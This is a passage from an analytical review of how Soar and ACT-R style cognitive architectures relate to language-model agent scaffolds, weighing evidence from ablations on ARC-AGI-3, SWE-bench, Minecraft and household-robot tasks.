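The comparison with production rules is loose, because almost any program that extends a text fits the formula. A person can read a production rule's condition but cannot interpret the billions of parameters that determine P(Y | X), as Sumers's group acknowledges. The account of memory and control is more useful because it gives engineers specific choices to make, but it is incomplete. According to *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026), CoALA separates facts from experiences but does not give them different rules for updating or forgetting. A note that the site stores weights in pounds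 should last until someone changes the code, while a note that the tests ran slowly yesterday can fade.

CoALA mostly described agents that already existed. Of the five agents in its main comparison, three had no long-term memory they could write to, and only Tree of Thoughts did all three of proposing, evaluating and selecting actions. Later engineers may have picked up ideas from Soar through CoALA, but the paper doesn't show that the earlier agents came from Soar.

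In 2025, Wray, Kirk and Laird, coming from Soar research, collected *cognitive design patterns*, solutions that recur across pre-transformer architectures, and looked for them in language-model agents. They also used the patterns to predict what today's agents lack and what researchers are likely to work on next. This makes the comparison more testable, because agents should later prove to need the patterns they now lack. The predictions come too late to count as foresight about language models, but they could still show that knowing the older designs is useful.

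Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* that CoALA left open how to build an agent. They define a *template* as a graph whose nodes are language models or tools and whose arrows show where each output goes. The graph has no cycles, so an iterative search has to rerun the template each round.

One of their examples helps a person decide how to phrase a message. It gathers advice, drafts several versions, describes the likely audiences, simulates their reactions and chooses the best draft. It follows a theory of communication called Rational Speech Acts, in which speakers reason about how listeners will interpret them. Another, the Modular Agentic Planner, uses separate language-model modules for jobs such as breaking up a task, proposing actions and checking for errors. This division is based on theories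 of the prefrontal cortex.

These are clear cases of engineers borrowing from cognitive science, but they borrowed theories of particular abilities, which are closer to Simon's "models of middle range" than to Newell's single theory of the mind. Liu's group also counts search and reinforcement learning algorithms as sources of templates, and many of those have no connection with human data.

### Nineteen matches between old and new

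Fan and Lan made the most detailed comparison so far, in a preprint that covers work up to 26 July 2026. They examined ten older architectures, including Soar, ACT-R, LIDA and BDI but not OpenCog or NARS. They compared these with eight families of general agent software, such as LangGraph and OpenHands, and 42 systems built around particular mechanisms. AIOS appears in both modern groups.

The comparison between agent scaffolds and cognitive architectures considers what information a mechanism uses, what triggers it, what it changes and whether the outcome affects later behavior. A shared label or a similar diagram is not enough to establish a match. For instance, saving a checkpoint counts as a Soar substate only if a particular kind of failure creates a separate place to solve the problem.

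Each match received two codes. The E code describes the relation between the old mechanism and the new one, and the D code describes how much of the mechanism actually runs:

| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | The modern source names the older architecture as its origin | CoALA |
| E2 | The modern system has a matching structure of state and control | Shepherd and Soar's substates |
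| E3 | It solves the same control problem with a different internal design | PALADIN and Soar's impasses |
| E4 | The structures look alike, with no evidence of transfer | AutoGen and Hearsay-II, an early speech-understanding system |
| D0 | Only the idea or label is similar | Calling a step "reflection" |
| D1 | Software offers an operation with a similar role | A command for storing memories |
| D2 | It also has matching components and stored information | A record of the agent's intention |
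| D3 | A trigger makes it carry out the matching control step | KnowNo's request for help |
| D4 | Experience changes how it makes such choices later | AgeMem, which learns how to manage its memory |

Keeping the codes separate prevents the mistake of assuming that an engineer who cites Soar has copied much of it, or that one who builds something similar has heard of it.

Fan and Lan's expanded list has 19 matches. Only one is coded E1, and its named source is BDI, not Soar or ACT-R. Four are coded E2, thirteen E3 and one E4. Yet 18 of the 19 reach D3 or D4. Modern agents therefore have working versions of many older mechanisms, but there is little documentary evidence that engineers took them from the older architectures. Fan and Lan conclude that many of the matches arose through independent convergence.

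Missing citations don't show that engineers came up with these ideas independently, though, since an engineer may have learned an idea in a university course and forgotten where it came from. The depth codes also record the best example Fan and Lan found for each mechanism, so an ordinary coding agent probably implements the mechanisms in much less depth.

Their most interesting finding about Soar concerns a combination of mechanisms. Soar classifies the impasse, opens a protected substate, returns a result that the higher state can use, and compiles the solution into a rule. Fan and Lan found parts of this process in different systems:

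| Part of Soar's process | Closest systems in the review | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Typed impasse | PALADIN and AgentDebugX choose a recovery according to the error or its cause | A separate state in which to solve the problem |
| Protected substate | Shepherd can return to an earlier point, branch off and try again | An impasse that creates the branch |
| Typed return | None of these three | A result in a fixed form that the higher state can use |
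| Compiled result | Reflexion and AgentHER learn from failed attempts | Conditions traced from the reasoning that solved the problem |

No system in the review combines all four. On the recipe site, a scaffold that did so would classify the failed test, preserve the current code and work on the repair in a separate branch. It would return one approved change, then save a rule to convert a weight only when it is in kilograms.

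Fan and Lan suggest several reasons for the gap. Different teams build memory, tools and error handling as interchangeable parts, and no part controls the others. Agents also store many lessons in ordinary language, whose meaning depends on how a model interprets them later. And it is easier to publish a better score for one component than to show that several work well together. These reasons are plausible, but engineers might also have left the parts separate because joining them brings little benefit. Fan and Lan make no claim about performance, so their review doesn't show whether joining the parts would help.

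Fan and Lan's method can eliminate a supposed gap. They began with six missing combinations and removed one after finding GraSP, a system that selects skills, checks each step, makes limited repairs and replans if those repairs fail. One of the remaining five is Soar's process, and another is ACT-R's link between a memory's activation, its retrieval time and the value of acting on it.

The codes need independent checking because one person assigned them, and Fan and Lan call them provisional. Two of the four examples they use to define the E codes also conflict with their own list. A system that combines BDI with a language model is an example of E2 in the definitions but is coded E1 in the list. The pairing of AIOS with EPIC, an architecture for modeling human timing, is an example of E4 in the definitions but is coded E3 in the list. The exact counts are therefore unreliable, but documented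 borrowing would still be rare if a few matches moved between codes.

### What a resemblance says about foresight

Some apparent connections are only shared words. Sequoia Capital's *"Goldilocks" Agents and the Power of Custom Cognitive Architectures* uses "cognitive architecture" for the control code that keeps a commercial agent focused on its job. An engineer can write such code without any theory of the mind, so the phrase is no evidence that Newell or Anderson was right. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) draws more carefully on the older work for vocabulary and analytical tools to describe language-model agents. This is useful to engineers, but describing an agent well in these terms doesn't necessarily show where its design came from.

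Inheritance is better evidence that a mechanism is valuable, because engineers chose the older idea over alternatives. It is still limited evidence of foresight, because when someone copies a mechanism that Soar's designers published, it reappears partly through their influence. The copy supports their forecast only if the mechanism also proves useful.

If engineers who know nothing of Soar arrive at the same mechanism, that could be better evidence of foresight than if they had copied it, especially if the match is surprising. Loops and stored notes are too common in software to count for much. An independent scaffold with all four parts of Soar's impasse process would be much stronger evidence, because there are many other ways to recover from an error. Ranking memories by recency and relevance falls in between, because the idea is specific but also useful in libraries and search engines.

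Independent convergence will also become harder to recognize. Liu's group expects that automated searches for agent designs would probably produce templates resembling known cognitive models and algorithms. But language models often run such searches, and their training text very likely includes descriptions of Soar and ACT-R. Any resemblance to those architectures could therefore come from the training data, even if no engineer intended it.

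### A network in place of the rules

The designers of cognitive architectures expected rules to handle most of what the language model now does. In the coding agent, the model usually proposes the next step, evaluates whether it makes sense and writes the code. It also supplies most of the background knowledge, such as what a kilogram is. Sumers's group describes this as replacing hand-written rules with what the model learns in training.

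Soar's designers had not ruled out neural networks beneath the cognitive band, but they did not predict that training on text would produce one component that could replace the rules for thousands of subjects. By 2021, Soar researchers including Wray were responding to that development by exploring language models as a source of knowledge for cognitive architectures.

More of the scaffold's structure may move into the network. In 2023, Sumers and colleagues imagined a model that could keep its entire memory in a very long context, list the possible actions and simulate each one. A still stronger model might do this without writing any steps down. They thought such extreme cases unlikely in the near future, but Liu and colleagues describe a smaller change in that direction. Many scaffolds that split a problem into parts predate reasoning models, which can often split problems themselves.

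Sumers's group suggests that CoALA might help researchers look for the same mechanisms inside a neural network. If researchers found that training had produced a mechanism that detects an impasse and works on it separately, without an engineer copying it from Soar, that would support Soar's account of problem solving.

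## Whether cognitive structure makes language-model agents more capable

An agent scaffold can have a working memory, an episodic memory and a decision cycle and still do no better than a plain loop. To find out whether these parts help, researchers have to run the same language model with and without them. They also have to run different models in the same scaffold, because a part that helped an older model may not help a newer one.

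Suppose researchers give two models 100 tasks, first in a plain loop and then with an added memory. The scores here are invented:

| | Plain loop | With memory | Gain from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Newer model, if training has absorbed the benefit | 75 | 77 | 2 |
| Newer model, if the benefit lasts | 60 | 80 | 20 |

Reading across a row gives the effect of the memory, and reading down a column gives the effect of the model. The newer model with memory gains 37 or 40 points over the older model in a plain loop. That comparison alone doesn't show that the model accounts for nearly all of the 37-point gain but only half of the 40-point gain.

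### Taking parts out of the 2023 agents

Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested Generative Agents by running 25 simulated characters through two days of game time. They then interviewed the characters with and without access to some of their memories, and 100 people ranked the answers by believability. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings like those used for online game players. The full system scored 29.9. It scored 26.9 without reflection, which draws general conclusions from memories, and 25.6 without reflection or planning. With no access to its memories it scored 21.2, below the 23.0 of human crowd workers who answered in character.

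Each removal reduced believability somewhat, but a character who can't remember the last two days will obviously give less convincing answers about them. Believability is also closer to psychological fidelity than to capability.

The Voyager paper uses a better measure of capability, the number of different items that the agent obtained in Minecraft. The agent found 93 percent fewer items when its curriculum, which picks tasks to suit what it can already do, was replaced with a random one. It found 73 percent fewer without the step that checks whether a task has succeeded. When the structure stayed the same, the agent found 5.7 times as many items using GPT-4 as using GPT-3.5. Both the structure and the model therefore mattered a great deal. The random curriculum was a weak comparison, though, because Minecraft's tools build on one another and a random order often includes items the agent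 can't make yet.

### What GPT-6 Astra gained by keeping its reasoning

The largest recent effect of a harness appeared on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that an agent must work out without instructions. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs it, tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses in September 2026. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The other uses the provider's own context management, which preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses *compaction*, condensing a long conversation so that the model can continue.

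Astra's best scores were 62.7 percent in the standard harness and 99.9 percent in the provider's. These came from different settings for how much the model reasons, so it is fairer to compare the harnesses at the same setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's context management | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
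| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so small differences mean little, but chance is a poor explanation for gaps this large.

An earlier test suggests how the gap arises. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. This left the model with only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With reasoning retained and compaction enabled, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much output.

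These results show that continuity of working memory matters for long tasks, which Soar's designers would have expected. They are much weaker evidence for the rest of a cognitive architecture. Neither harness detects impasses, opens substates or compiles rules, and the standard harness already had a form of memory in the model's notes. Each test also changed two features at once, so we can't tell how much each feature contributed.

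OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so the standard harness removes reasoning that Astra had learned to use. A model trained to rely on written notes might have lost less performance. The gap therefore reflects how much unfamiliar conditions hurt Astra's performance as well as the value of memory.

Changing the model in the standard harness also has a large effect. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports 7.8 percent for Sol and 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5, compared with Astra's 62.7. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8. Like the misleading comparison in the invented example, this one changes both the model and the harness.

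### A complete record and a way to search it

Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolated one kind of memory more cleanly in *PRO-LONG*. They gave ordinary coding agents, which can already write files and run programs, a log of every action and the resulting board. The agents could search this log with code. On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, the log raised the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 by 15.7 to 21.0 points.

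GPT-5.5 scored 24.0 percent without the log and 41.2 percent with it. Fox and colleagues then varied what the agent could do with the log:

| Tools for using the log | GPT-5.5's score |
|---|---|
| Reading files | 23.1% |
| Also searching for patterns in the text | 27.2% |
| Also running Python programs | 38.3% |
| Also writing and editing files | 41.2% |

An agent that could only read the log did no better than one that had every tool except the log, so the log helped only when the agent had a good way to search it. The agent's own notes mattered less. When the researchers erased its other files after every call, the agent lost about four points without a log and only half a point with one.

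Like Soar's episodic memory, the log fills automatically, so the agent doesn't have to judge what is important. ACT-R lets unused facts fade because people can't search everything they remember, but an agent can search a log of 320,000 lines with a short program. Fox and colleagues also point out that a detail may become important only much later, after a summary has left it out.

The log made little difference in games where the current board showed most of what the agent needed, but it helped more in others. In a maze where the agent had to move two blocks at once, GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent with the log and 34.2 percent without it. In the dungeon game NetHack, where death ends a game for good, the researchers let agents play five games in a row and keep their logs. The log gave GPT-5.6 only a modest advantage in the first game, but after five games its average best score was 24.5 percent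 with the log and 13.5 percent without it, as one would expect if the agent was learning from its earlier games.

More elaborate structure added little beyond the log. Arcgentica, which uses an orchestrator and four subagents (Explorer, Theorist, Tester and Solver), scored 39.0 percent with Opus 4.6, compared with 42.4 for the log. WorldModeler, which has about 600 lines of instructions, beat the log by 45.1 to 41.2 with GPT-5.5 but cost 5.8 times as much in tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. Scores vary by several points between runs, so neither difference is decisive.

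### Simple and elaborate coding scaffolds

Coding offers more comparisons because many scaffolds can use the same models. *mini-SWE-agent* is about as simple as a scaffold can be, with some 200 lines of code and a single tool for running commands. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores for it and for the scaffolds that the models' own developers used on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults:

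| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Developer's scaffold | Gain | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4 / 4.5 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 4.1 | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 76.2% | 2.0 | 8% |

In some cases a newer model outperformed its predecessor without the elaborate scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better in the minimal scaffold than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had in its developer's scaffold. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 78.8 percent in the minimal scaffold, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.2 percent in the more complex one.

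However, the falling gains in the table exaggerate the trend, because better models have fewer failures left to correct. Among the Claude models, the share of failures that the developer's scaffold removed fell only from 23 to 18 percent. The survey also groups two Opus models together and relies partly on developers' own reports, so its comparisons are not fully controlled.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a more careful test with three models, three scaffolds and 642 tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32 percent of the variation in success, differences between models 2.7 percent, and differences between scaffolds 0.3 percent. The models' share would probably have been larger if the test had included a much weaker model. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that changing a model's scaffold moved its success rate by 0 to 8 percentage points but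 changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40. A better scaffold may therefore save a lot of money without helping the model solve many more problems.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, ran ten models in mini-SWE-agent and in OpenCode, a full commercial-style scaffold. OpenCode helped stronger models less than weaker ones on fault repair. On larger, more open-ended tasks, such as generating a whole code repository, the stronger models were the ones that could make use of it.

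They also added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. Structured tools and task-specific subagents, such as one that compares the new program's behavior with the original's, helped most reliably. Compressing the context could make results worse, as could subagents for general stages of software development, such as design and testing. With all the components together, the two models they tested gained 7.4 and 6.2 points. The researchers ran every model with its reasoning mode off, so models that reason before they act might benefit less.

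*Harness Engineering* (2026) reports another component test, on a scaffold evolved by an automated process. Long-term memory added 5.6 points and tools added 3.3, while the written instructions to the model lowered its score by 2.3.

A part of an agent's workflow can be strongly associated with success but contribute little to it. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, agents that ran tests after their last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving the task. But in an experiment described in *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), instructions that added or removed testing changed the success rate by at most 2.6 points. Agents may be more likely to run a final test when the work has already gone well.

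### Language models joined to Soar and ACT-R

The most direct test of the older designs is to combine one with a language model. In *NL2GenSym*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had language models write Soar rules for 100 water-jug problems described in English. One model wrote the rules, Soar ran them, and a second model read the record of the run and suggested improvements.

With one example to copy and no critic, the Qwen model wrote working rules for 66 percent of the problems. The full system raised this to 91 percent, and removing the critic lowered it by 23 percentage points. The new rules solved the problems in an average of 16 decisions, compared with about 27,000 for a simple handwritten set and a minimum of 8.

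The higher success rate is good evidence that a model writes better Soar rules when the rules are run and corrected, though the full system also got many more attempts. The thousandfold reduction is less impressive, because the handwritten rules were deliberately basic. One of the discoveries was to avoid returning to a state already visited, which a programmer would normally include from the start. Yuan and colleagues did not compare the system with a language model that solved the puzzles directly or wrote an ordinary search program, so the experiment doesn't show that Soar made the model more capable.

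*CogRec* does compare its system with the language model working alone. The task was to predict which film or business a user would choose next, using data from MovieLens, Amazon and Yelp. On MovieLens, the correct item was in CogRec's top ten 31.2 percent of the time, compared with 29.0 percent for DeepSeek-V3 alone and 5.1 percent for Soar with about 20 handwritten rules. CogRec also beat the language model by about two percentage points on the other two datasets.

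Turning off chunking brought CogRec's results close to those of the language model alone, which suggests that the stored rules produced the gain. But CogRec started with about 500 rules written by the language model and could query it again at each impasse, whereas DeepSeek-V3 alone answered from a single prompt. A fairer comparison would give DeepSeek-V3 the same number of queries and a plain file of its earlier answers. If it then did as well as CogRec, the benefit would come from remembering answers, not from Soar's way of compiling them.

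In *Cognitive LLMs*, Wu, Oltramari and colleagues (2024) built LLM-ACTR by converting an ACT-R model's decisions into numerical representations and using them to fine-tune a language model on manufacturing decisions. It did better than language models that were only prompted to reason step by step. However, the task was narrow, and the comparison doesn't isolate what ACT-R contributed, because fine-tuning on relevant examples usually helps with or without it.

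Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) varied the model instead. In *From Language to Action*, they gave four language models the same working memory, episodic memory and set of tools for controlling a simulated household robot. The robot first had to put three objects on a shelf and then swap two of them, which meant finding somewhere to set one down.

| Model | Objects on the shelf | Swap | Swap attempts |
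|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 16 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | 75.5% | 306 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 80% | 66.2% | 320 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 44.4% | 81 |

Results with the same structure therefore ranged from frequent failure to complete success, although the Claude result comes from few attempts and the researchers ran compressed versions of DeepSeek and Qwen. In earlier trials, models with around 24 billion parameters could not combine the actions into a sequence at all.

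Adding memories of up to three previous attempts reduced the number of tool calls but had no clear effect on success. One likely reason is that the agent rated its own attempts, and those ratings were stored with the memories. DeepSeek rated every attempt a success, so its memories could lead it to repeat a plan that had failed. Soar's chunking has the same weakness. The rooms and starting positions never changed, so the study is a poor test of whether memory helps in new situations.

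### Lasting structure or a temporary aid

These experiments may show that structure is a lasting source of capability, because any agent on a long task needs to store and retrieve information. They may instead show that scaffolds make up for weaknesses that later training removes, as Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" would suggest.

The second reading fits best where the structure supplies a strategy. WorldModeler and a similar harness called Schema instruct the agent to write a simulator of each game and plan with it. The agents that Fox and colleagues tested sometimes did this unasked when given only the log and a short prompt, writing rules for how a board changes and using them to search for a route. ARC Prize likewise observed Astra inventing its own compact notation for the objects and rules of a game. Hand-written strategies can also fail to transfer. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.6, using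 a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1 percent on a game the harness was built for and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one.

The first reading has better support where the structure preserves information. A stronger model can work out a better plan, but it can't recover an observation the scaffold has discarded. The complete log helped all three models that Fox and colleagues tried on ARC-AGI-3, and it helped most in the games where the past mattered. Hu and colleagues' results on open-ended programming are also evidence against the idea that better models always need less structure.

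Training may even make a model depend more on its scaffold. Retaining reasoning and compacting the context added 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score and 36 to Astra's at maximum effort. The two tests used different sets of games, so the difference between these gains may not be real, but there is no sign that the newer model needed these features less. OpenAI trains its models with these features, and each generation can learn to use them better.
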